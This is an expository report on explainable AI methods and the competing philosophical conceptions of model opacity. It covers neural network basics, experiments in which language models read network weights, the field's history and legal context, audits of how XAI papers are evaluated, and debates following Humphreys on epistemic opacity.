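# Explainable AI methods and the competing conceptions of opacity in machine learning

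## What a learned model is and why people call it opaque

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods that make the workings or outputs of AI models understandable to people. The field exists because many models learned from data are opaque. Their developers can run them, copy them and measure how often they are right, but cannot say how they arrive at a given output. Computer scientists have mostly treated this as a technical problem and built many explanation methods to address it. Philosophers disagree considerably about what the opacity consists of. Both groups take for granted some ideas about what a model is and how it is made.

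### Models, parameters and training

A learned model is a function that takes an input, such as the details of a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction, such as "will repay" or "cat". Its parameters are the numbers that determine which function it is. For example, the lines y = 2x + 1 and y = 5x − 3 share the form y = ax + b and differ only in the parameters a and b. Learned models work the same way on a larger scale. People choose the general form, and a procedure called training sets the parameters.

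A decision tree is one of the simplest forms of learned model. If a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, the first question in its tree might be whether the applicant earns less than 30,000 euros a year. For those who do, the next question is whether they have missed more than one payment in the past two years. For everyone else, it is whether the loan exceeds half their annual income. Each of the four routes ends in a prediction. Writing this model down takes ten entries: a topic and a cut-off for each of the three questions, plus the four predictions. A loan officer could memorise it in a minute and apply it without a computer.

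A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function σ that acts roughly as a threshold. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ therefore computes σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), and its output becomes an input to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

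Even a small network has thousands of parameters. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) uses one that recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image), two layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. That makes 784 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 26,432 weights, and with one bias for each of the 74 neurons, 26,506 parameters. Large language models have far more. DeepSeek (2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active at any one step, and the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion. Reading one parameter a second, a person would need just under seven and a half hours for the digit network and about 89,000 years for Kimi K3.

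Training starts from largely arbitrary initial weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual case, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. A loss function measures how far a prediction f(x) is from the correct answer y; one common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². The learning algorithm then changes the weights repeatedly to reduce the average loss on the training examples. Most algorithms use some version of gradient descent. For each weight w, the computer calculates how the loss L would respond to a small change in w, then moves w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The new value is w − η·∂L/∂w, where the learning rate η controls the size of the step. After training, the developers test the network on examples they held back. The digit network, trained on 60,000 images,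 correctly classified 96.7% of 10,000 new ones.

No one decides what a particular weight should be or what it is for. This is the main difference from ordinary software, where a programmer wrote each instruction for a purpose.

### Having every number and still not knowing why

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that they can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that they understand those lines. After training, they also have every weight and can inspect every computation the network performs. Yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the code, weights and computations. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts neural networks with physics, where a theory can fail because its equations do not match the material. A neural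 network is its mathematics and code, so no such mismatch is possible. When researchers fail to predict what it will do, the difficulty is in understanding mathematics they already have in full.

The companies that build the largest models say similar things about their own systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that when such a system summarises a document, its makers have "no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it picks one word over another. He was arguing for more research into the problem, so he had reason to stress it, but his rivals seem to agree. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every leading laboratory now has a team working to find out what its own AI is doing.

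Lillicrap and Kording think a complete description of a trained network does little to help people understand it because what the network has learned may not be compressible. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough never to lose one. Nobody knows a comparably short recipe for judging a position in the board game Go. A network that recognises everyday objects has to absorb a great many specific facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them, and these may not reduce to anything a person could take in. Lillicrap and Kording offer this as a conjecture and allow that somebody may yet find a compact description.

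Some recent experiments show fairly clearly that having access to a model differs from understanding it, because they gave AI systems every weight as text. Goworek and colleagues trained networks to play three simple games on a 10 × 10 grid and gave the weights to GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, which had no tools and no way to run the networks. The prompt said what kind of object each input stood for. From about 17,000 numbers, Astra worked out where things were on the board in every run, and it correctly named one of the games as Whac-A-Mole. But it mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by standing still, but Astra concluded that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids standing still.

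Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a similar test with another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. One classifier sorted satellite pictures by land cover with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude identified it as a classifier of animal photographs. In another trial, Ahmed changed the order of a network's outputs. Claude still found the group of outputs that belonged together, but it got every name wrong because it followed the usual order of a well-known dataset. Both studies are small, with many conditions run only once or a few times, and a human expert with good tools might succeed where one AI reader failed. They are still decent evidence that having all of a network's numbers is not enough to tell what it does.

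A network's opacity seems to depend at least as much on how it organises its computation as on its number of parameters. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology first reported that Astra can write a network for the game Breakout directly, without any training. The network in their report has 20,486 weights, of which 815 are nonzero. Goworek and colleagues repeated the experiment, then gave two AI systems a Breakout network written by Astra and asked them to translate it into ordinary code. Working independently, both produced programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network follows a simple plan: two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. A trained network of the same kind uses nearly all of its weights, and no such plan can simply be read from them.

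### Four questions about opacity

"Opaque" therefore covers quite different situations. Four questions help distinguish them: what is hidden, from whom, why, and whether anything could remove the opacity. The conceptions of opacity in the literature all differ in their answers.

Suppose the bank refuses to show its decision tree to applicants. The loan officer knows the ten-entry rule, but the applicant does not. The bank hides the tree for business reasons and could end the opacity by publishing it. Now suppose the bank replaces the tree with a large neural network and publishes all the weights. Nothing is secret, but the applicant, the loan officer and even the developer, who had the weights all along, cannot explain how those weights lead from an application to a refusal. The reason might be the size of the network, the way it organises its computation, or the limits of human minds, and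 researchers disagree about whether any method could remove this opacity.

Opacity can also concern how a model was trained. Stein and Raidl distinguish not knowing which real-world patterns a network encodes from not understanding how its weights develop during training. The second kind affects even the designers, who have full access to the process. Stein and Raidl attribute it to features of training itself, such as its sensitivity to the initial weights. They suspect that part of it may be irreducible, because a procedure without those features would no longer learn in the same way.

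A model can be opaque to some of its stakeholders and not to others, because the people who build it, use it, check it or live with its decisions know different things. The philosopher Paul Humphreys accounts for this by defining opacity in terms of what a given agent does not know at a given time.

### Explaining one output or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as a bank's decision to turn down a particular applicant. A global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general. In the three-question tree, the local explanation is the pair of answers that led to the refusal, and the global explanation is the whole tree. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) further divides global explanation into understanding the entire model at once and understanding its separate parts.

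Even with a decision tree, a person may be able to follow a single prediction without understanding the whole model. A tree that sorts each applicant using twenty yes-or-no questions can have 2²⁰ end points, or a little over a million. Any single refusal still has a local explanation of twenty answers, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes the general point that the size of a tree may grow much faster than the time it takes to reach a prediction.

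There are also two ways to get an explanation. One is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for people to read directly. The other is to produce a post-hoc explanation, after training, for a model that wasn't built to be readable. For example, a picture can highlight the pixels that counted most towards the label "cat". Lipton points out that post-hoc explanations can be useful without revealing any mechanism, as when a diagnostic system shows similar past cases to support its diagnosis. People also explain their own decisions, though nobody can read their brains. However, a post-hoc explanation might not match what the model actually computes, a risk that inherently interpretable models avoid because the model itself is the explanation.

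Lipton argues against sorting whole families of models into readable and unreadable ones, with trees on one side and networks on the other. His strictest test, simulatability, is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Very deep trees and very long lists of rules fail it, and he thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than they are. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise warns that people can't follow a model made of a great many simple rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees to avoid this problem.

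Simulatability also has a weakness. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could do the digit network's calculation for one image by hand in a little over nine eight-hour days. They would most likely get the right digit but have hardly any idea why. If a "reasonable time" could be that long, the test would measure stamina, so the time has to be short enough for the person to keep the whole calculation in mind.

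### Transparent, interpretable, explainable

These three words have no agreed definitions. Lipton wrote in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* still calls the concept ill-defined. Even a narrow technical term can mean different things to different authors. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe the training procedure, such as whether we can prove that it will settle on a single solution, and he concludes that deep neural networks lack it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* applies the same term to models whose mathematical process from input to output can be fully examined. Taken literally, that definition would include Kimi K3, since anyone can download its weights.

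Researchers also disagree about how the terms relate to each other. Lipton treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as two competing notions of interpretability. A widely used overview by Arrieta and colleagues, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), instead distinguishes interpretability from explainability. As *NEWRON* (2021) summarises it, interpretability is a passive feature of a model, the degree to which people can understand it as it stands, while explainability is an active feature that covers whatever the model or its makers do to explain how it works.

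The rest of this report uses the following terms in fixed senses. "Transparent" is the opposite of "opaque" and is likewise relative. A model or process is transparent to a particular person in a particular respect when that person knows or understands that aspect of it. "Interpretable" is short for "inherently interpretable" and applies only to models that people can read directly. The bank's secret tree is therefore interpretable but opaque to the applicant. "Explainable" is the broadest of the three terms. A model or an output is explainable when some method can produce an explanation of it that people can follow, even if the model itself is unreadable. "Explainable AI" covers work on both readable models and post-hoc explanations. In titles and quotations, all these terms keep their original senses.

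## How explainable AI became a research field

### From expert systems to neural networks

Researchers have wanted AI systems that people can follow for nearly as long as AI has existed. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces this goal to 1958, when John McCarthy, a founder of the field, outlined systems that would be transparent by design. Expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, later put the idea into practice. MYCIN, a prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used rules such as "if the organism is a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen, it may be *Bacteroides*". A doctor could ask how the program had reached a diagnosis and get a list of the rules it had applied. The doctor could understand each step because people had written every rule.

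Even then, an explanation could differ from the computation behind it. SOPHIE, a tutoring program for electronics, explained its troubleshooting in qualitative terms that students could follow, but it relied on a numerical circuit simulator.

Neural networks contain no hand-written rules, so in the 1990s researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. One approach used each neuron's weights to find combinations of inputs that would activate it. Another used only the network's inputs and outputs. For the bank's network, researchers would feed in thousands of invented loan applications, record the answers, and build a decision tree that matched them as often as possible. A person could read the resulting tree, but its agreement with the network would not prove that the network computed its answers in the same way.

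Van Lent and colleagues introduced the abbreviation "XAI" in 2004. They hoped for a system that could show users a chain of reasoning from their order to the program's behaviour. The name did not catch on at first. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found one work a year from 2004 to 2006, then two in 2017.

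In 2012 a deep neural network, meaning one with many layers, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and similar networks soon replaced older methods on other tasks. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, attribute much of the interest in explanation methods to the rise of deep learning.

### DARPA's programme and the surveys

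The term XAI became popular after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used it for a large funding programme. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) dates the launch to 2016, while *Explainable AI (XAI) for PHM of Industrial Asset* (2021) gives 2017. The dates probably differ because DARPA called for proposals in 2016 and the teams started work in 2017.

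DARPA wanted models that were easier to explain but still predicted accurately. It also wanted users to understand individual decisions, know a system's strengths and weaknesses, and anticipate what it would do next. DARPA proposed three strategies. The first was to build interpretable models. The second, "deep explanation", was to change how a neural network is trained so that it learns features people can recognise. The third, "model induction", was to infer an approximate, readable model from the original's inputs and outputs without changing the original, much as some rule-extraction methods had done.

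In practice, the programme concentrated on post-hoc and local explanations of deep networks, according to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020). Programme participants recall in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that it also included a series of user studies to check whether explanations helped, and that reasonable quantitative measures for those studies were hard to find. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review written for the programme, has a chapter on evaluating XAI systems with human participants.

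Methods soon became so numerous that researchers needed surveys to keep track of them. Adadi and Berrada published *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* in 2018, and Guidotti and colleagues published *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* the same year. A 2019 overview by Arrieta and colleagues presented XAI as part of a broader effort towards responsible AI. Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the problem they solve, using four categories that Nauta and colleagues later adopted. Two of these, "outcome explanation" and "transparent box design", amount to local explanation and inherently interpretable models. The other two are global. For the bank's neural network, "model explanation" would mean imitating the whole network with a readable model, and "model inspection" would mean showing one property of it, such as how its predictions change with income. By 2021 there were so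 many surveys that *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the surveys themselves.

### How fast the literature grew

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's search for "explainable artificial intelligence" found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018, 934 from 2022, 1,274 from 2023 and 1,963 from 2024. The number of works found for "interpretable machine learning" rose 240-fold, from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. AI research as a whole also grew quickly, but far less. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports a tenfold increase in papers at five leading AI conferences, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

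Broader searches give larger numbers. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, another publication database, for "machine learning" together with "interpretable" or "explainable". Their two largest counts for 2025 are 8,097 and 7,767 publications, but their text is inconsistent about which count belongs to which word. The two counts should not be added, because many papers probably appear in both. Such searches also include papers that only apply an existing explanation method to, say, medical data.

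Some of the growth may come from researchers using a new name for older kinds of work. Nauta and colleagues searched paper titles from twelve major computer science conferences and kept 361 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced, applied or evaluated an XAI method. Only five were from 2014 and three from 2015, which Nauta and colleagues suggest may be because the vocabulary was not yet in use. The number rose from 2016 and jumped in 2018, but they did not find the exponential growth that Adadi and Berrada had reported.

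The topics have changed too. Nauta and colleagues found that feature-importance scores were the most common type of explanation. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) identified 617 XAI papers from 2023 and 2024 at three machine-learning conferences. Of these, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, 18% with feature attribution and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to translate a network's internal computations into algorithms people can understand. Mechanistic interpretability developed largely on blogs and forums, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, so publication databases miss much of it.

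### Legal pressure

Some lenders had to explain credit refusals long before XAI existed. In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons, even if it uses an opaque model. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, started a much larger debate. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, says that people subject to such decisions should have the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". But recitals are not binding, and lawmakers had removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles during negotiations. Goodman and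 Flaxman argued that the GDPR nevertheless creates such a right, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that it does not. Selbst and Powles thought the label "right to explanation" mattered less than Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice resolved much of this dispute in February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not suffice. By the same reasoning, a bank probably could not comply by sending a rejected applicant its neural network's weights.

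Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, have an explicit right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. The package postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the group that Article 86 covers and to 2 August 2028 for the rest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so its formal start date may not have changed, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

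Legal compliance does not seem to be the main reason people use XAI methods. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, only three named compliance as a goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug a model. The sample is small and may include few people from banks or other heavily regulated businesses.

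### A field without a definition of its aim

Critics soon complained that XAI researchers had not said what they were trying to achieve. Lipton objected in 2016 that interpretability had no formal definition and that many researchers called their models interpretable without giving an argument. Their reasons for wanting interpretability ranged from trust to fairness to learning about causes, and a method that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another.

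In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Their main concern was that researchers mostly relied on recognising interpretability when they saw it, so they proposed three levels of testing. In the most demanding, domain experts use explanations in a real task, such as loan officers reviewing actual applications. In a less demanding test, lay people do a simplified version of the task. The third involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in an explanation. They thought this last kind worked best once user studies had shown that people could understand that type of model.

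A definition in terms of human understanding still leaves open what counts as an explanation. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) complained that the field had not answered this question despite its enormous popularity. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". That may be a reason for the refusal, but it is not an explanation. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the person's purpose in asking, lets the person act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true. The same statement may therefore be an explanation for a developer but not for an applicant.

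The complaint has persisted as the field has grown. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of the 617 papers they reviewed proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. They want researchers to work more on such foundations. They also answer the objection that deep learning, too, advanced through trial and error before anyone had a theory of it. Deep-learning researchers, they argue, could at least see their predictions improve, whereas XAI researchers have no comparably clear measure of progress.

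Researchers could work without a definition partly because they largely agreed on which models were opaque. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, call this shared assumption the "received view". It treats opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems that results from their being complex and "sub-symbolic", which roughly means that they compute with numbers that mean nothing individually to people. Guidotti and colleagues, for example, list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable models, and Arrieta and colleagues describe such models as interpretable by themselves.

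Facchini and Termine object that the same model can be transparent for one purpose and opaque for another. Some neuroscientists who study vision find deep networks more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built a little like a brain could recognise objects. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a network, since neither reveals the biological mechanism. Facchini and Termine suspect that the received view is popular because most XAI researchers are computer scientists, who usually want to understand a system's inner workings and check its reliability, both of which are easier with simple symbolic models.

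A defender could reply that the biologist fully understands the tree but is puzzled by the disease. That seems right, and it allows a narrower version of the received view that is only about how a model works. But GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network is a problem even for this version, because it is sub-symbolic yet not opaque in this sense.

### How XAI papers test their claims

Without an agreed aim, it is hard to say what counts as a successful explanation, and early papers often did little testing. According to Nauta and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada found that only 5% of the papers they analysed evaluated their method and quantified the result. Nunes and Jannach examined 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 and found that only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

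In their own audit of the 312 papers in their collection that introduced a method, Nauta and colleagues found quantitative tests in 58%. This suggests that practice has improved, although their choice of leading conferences may have raised the figure. Another 33% relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Such examples are weak evidence because an odd-looking explanation may come from a bad explanation method or from a bad model. If the bank's network had learned to refuse loans requested on Mondays, an accurate explanation would look absurd. Many quantitative tests have the same weakness. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, and 73 papers tested just one of them, often whether the explanation agreed with what people already believed.

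Tests with people are rarer. The largest audit is *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which cites two small earlier audits, one by Miller and colleagues and one by Wells and Bednarz.

| Audit | Papers examined | Papers with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 from a 2017 workshop | 0% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 on reinforcement learning | 32% |
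| Nauta and colleagues | 312 introducing a method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from Scopus, over about a decade | 0.7% |

The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for expressions such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", read only the 253 papers that matched, and found a human study in 128 of them. They would have missed any paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. They would also have missed a paper whose abstract mentions only "a user study", because their search terms do not include the word "study". They point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the true share would be just 7%.

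The other figures also have weaknesses. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about each paper, and they agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The 22% that Nauta and colleagues report is probably the best estimate for papers introducing new methods at major conferences, because people read and coded each paper. However, fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved domain experts, or about 5% of all 312 papers.

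Many of the human studies are also weak. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers only asked people whether they found something explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously worse one.

Not every XAI paper needs a user study. Some researchers quoted by Nauta and colleagues warn that participants prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts more accurate ones at a disadvantage. Suh and colleagues accept that work aimed at scientific discovery may not need broad testing with people, since experts can check the discovered principles directly. But computational tests alone cannot establish that a model is understandable to doctors or loan officers, because that is a claim about people.

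Practitioners face the same uncertainty. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested faithfulness or simply assumed it. Even so, 26 found XAI methods at least moderately helpful. People with good experiences may have been more willing to respond, and an explanation can seem helpful without being accurate.

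While computer scientists were developing XAI methods, philosophers were trying to define the opacity these methods were supposed to remedy. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) writes that the growing number of XAI papers and philosophical conceptions of opacity gives the impression that machine-learning models have an opacity problem. She asks how far opacity prevents people from using these models to explain and understand the world.

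## Opacity as what a person cannot know about a computation

Philosophers who write about machine learning often take their definition of opacity from Paul Humphreys, who devised it for computer simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that approximates the behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. A climate model, for example, might start from the current state of the air and the oceans, calculate their state half an hour later, and repeat the calculation millions of times. Scientists often use simulations because they cannot solve a model's equations with a formula.

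In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys called the relationship between the start and the end of many simulations epistemically opaque because people cannot directly inspect or verify most of the steps in between. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this can happen when the computer works too fast for people to follow or when no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs.

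Five years later, Humphreys (2009) gave a general definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys answered that simulations push people away from the centre of science. Since the 1940s, scientists have been able to automate the route from a theory to its applications so thoroughly that parts of it are completely inaccessible to them.

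### The parts of the definition

According to Humphreys, a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if at least one "epistemically relevant" element of the process is unknown to X at t. This definition has no degrees, though Humphreys remarks that readers could easily define partial and full opacity.

The process is a computation as it runs. Humphreys insists that stored code is not yet a simulation. The bank's neural network involves at least two such processes, training and prediction, and a person may know much more about one than about the other.

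Because the definition mentions an agent and a time, a model can be opaque to some people and not others, and can stop being opaque to someone. For example, a bank's decision tree would stop being opaque to an applicant who read it after the bank published it. When people call a model opaque without saying to whom, Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests reading this as "opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability".

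The hardest part of Humphreys's definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". He says only that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to include. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies the definition to machine learning and proposes that an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain another element or the output. He also thinks that different stakeholders need different elements. A bank teller who uses a loan-assessment system has to know what kind of data to enter and which output to pass on, while the engineers who maintain it have to know the variables in between.

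### What "impossible" means

Humphreys calls a process *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if it is impossible, given X's nature, for X to know all of the process's relevant elements. A process can meet this definition even if each step is easy to check, because X may still be unable to check them all.

Suppose a computation consists of a billion multiplications and a person checks one every second. The check would take 31.7 years without sleep, or 95 years at eight hours every day. An ordinary laptop can do the same multiplications in about a second or less.

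A billion multiplications is a small number in machine learning. The digit network performs 26,432 for each image, so one pass through its 60,000 training images takes about 1.6 billion, not counting those that adjust the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at each step. At roughly one multiplication per parameter, a person checking one multiplication per second would need about 1,550 years to check one step.

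There is no logical contradiction in somebody living for 1,550 years and doing multiplications throughout, so Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject the logical reading of impossibility. They also see problems with the metaphysical and physical readings. The metaphysical reading would require an account of human nature, which philosophers have disputed since Aristotle, and the physical reading would depend on the choice of physical theory. They settle on a common-sense reading, on which a process is essentially opaque to people if they cannot check it with their finite time, space and mental capacity.

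This fits Humphreys' own view. He titled one section of his paper "In practice, not in principle", and he dismissed appeals to a future computer that calculates everything in no time as "a philosophical fantasy". (The sentence in which he sums up the point is garbled in print, and Durán and Formanek have to guess where the words "in practice" belong.)

On the practical reading, "essentially" is slightly misleading, because what people can do in practice changes even when their nature does not. A thousand people working eight hours a day could check the billion multiplications in about five weeks. Zednik counts money and computing power among an agent's limits, and infers that explanation methods can make fewer things impossible by helping people use these resources better. Similarly, Humphreys says that if mathematicians found a formula for a model that scientists can now only simulate, the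 opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

### Whether nearly everything is opaque

Few people who use a thermometer know everything that happens inside it. If every unknown detail made a process opaque, the definition would cover almost any instrument and capture little that is specific to computers. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that opacity in Humphreys' sense is common outside computing. Many brain processes are opaque in this way, for instance, and people recognised such opacity in nature and society long ago. They used the word "sympathy" for mechanisms whose beginning and end they could see, but not the process between.

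Humphreys has a partial answer. He grants that philosophers have long debated whether users need to know how an instrument works, and that no one person in a large research team understands the whole project. He thinks the opacity of simulations has a very different source, which is that their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. This is a reasonable defence of his claim that simulations are new. But his definition does not mention the source of a person's ignorance, so only the word "relevant" can exclude the thermometer.

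### Which steps are relevant

Beisbart argues that the word "relevant" creates a dilemma, because a simulation might not be opaque whether its elements are large or small. Large elements, such as the state of the climate at a given time, seem relevant, but scientists can know their results by looking at the output. If the elements are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, and Humphreys himself accepted that leaving out some details can improve understanding.

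Durán and Formanek avoid the dilemma by tying relevance to justification. They treat a computation as an argument for its result and the steps of that argument as the relevant elements. To know the steps, a person must have access to them and be able to survey them, that is, check them all in finite time. The idea of surveying comes from a debate about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 cases, too many for anyone to check by hand.

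What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, can treat its whole operation as one step. A programmer who knew all the hardware could justify every step of a program that only displays "hello world", so running it would not be opaque to them. Beisbart agrees that this proposal avoids his dilemma, because a person could not check all of a large simulation by hand, however it was divided into steps.

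However, linking opacity to justification can also make the problem look much smaller. Durán argues elsewhere that researchers are interested only in the limited information that helps justify their results. If a program's record of success is enough to justify a result, its individual multiplications may be irrelevant, and the simulation may not be opaque in any interesting sense. In their joint paper, Durán and Formanek accept that simulations are opaque but argue that scientists can still trust the results of a reliable process, a position they call computational reliabilism. Whether a simulation counts as opaque therefore depends on what one thinks a justification has to include.

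Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of poor software engineering, because people can understand and correct a program built from well-designed modules. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity of its own, since modules by design hide details from the programmers who use them. This reply is not entirely convincing, because a programmer can usually read a module's code. But even a perfectly organised climate model performs far too many calculations for anyone to check.

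### Knowing every step without understanding

Beisbart mainly objects that opacity involves more than unchecked steps. He thinks Durán and Formanek have redescribed the familiar task of verification, in which programmers establish that a simulation solves its equations correctly. Programmers cannot do this by hand, so they run the program on problems with known answers.

He then imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next, but she may not realise that the earlier value helped to cause the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong. On Durán and Formanek's definition the simulation is not opaque to Susan, yet she doesn't understand why it produced its result. Humphreys was aware of a similar problem and quotes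 the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a record of every molecule in a glass of water would be "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature.

Beisbart therefore defines opacity by how difficult average scientists would find it to know and understand why an outcome arose, once they have set up the method and applied it for the first time. Unlike Humphreys' definition, this one allows degrees of opacity. A method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are.

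Beisbart's example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, which predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. He thinks scientists can know why the model gave this figure, because they know its starting conditions and equations and have tests showing that the program solves the equations well enough. Understanding why is much harder. Beisbart follows the philosopher Alison Hills in holding that it requires being able to work out what would happen in similar cases. Scientists would have to be able to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would have to be different for it to predict 0.32 metres.

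Johannes Lenhard thinks scientists can acquire some of this ability by running the model many times with different settings and looking at visualisations of the results. They get a feel for how the model behaves without following its steps. Beisbart agrees that this helps, but he thinks it takes a lot of computing time and is imprecise. A low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one processor to simulate a month, so a single run from 1990 to 2100 would take about 220 days. Even after many runs, scientists might learn only that rainfall increases with some parameter, not by how much.

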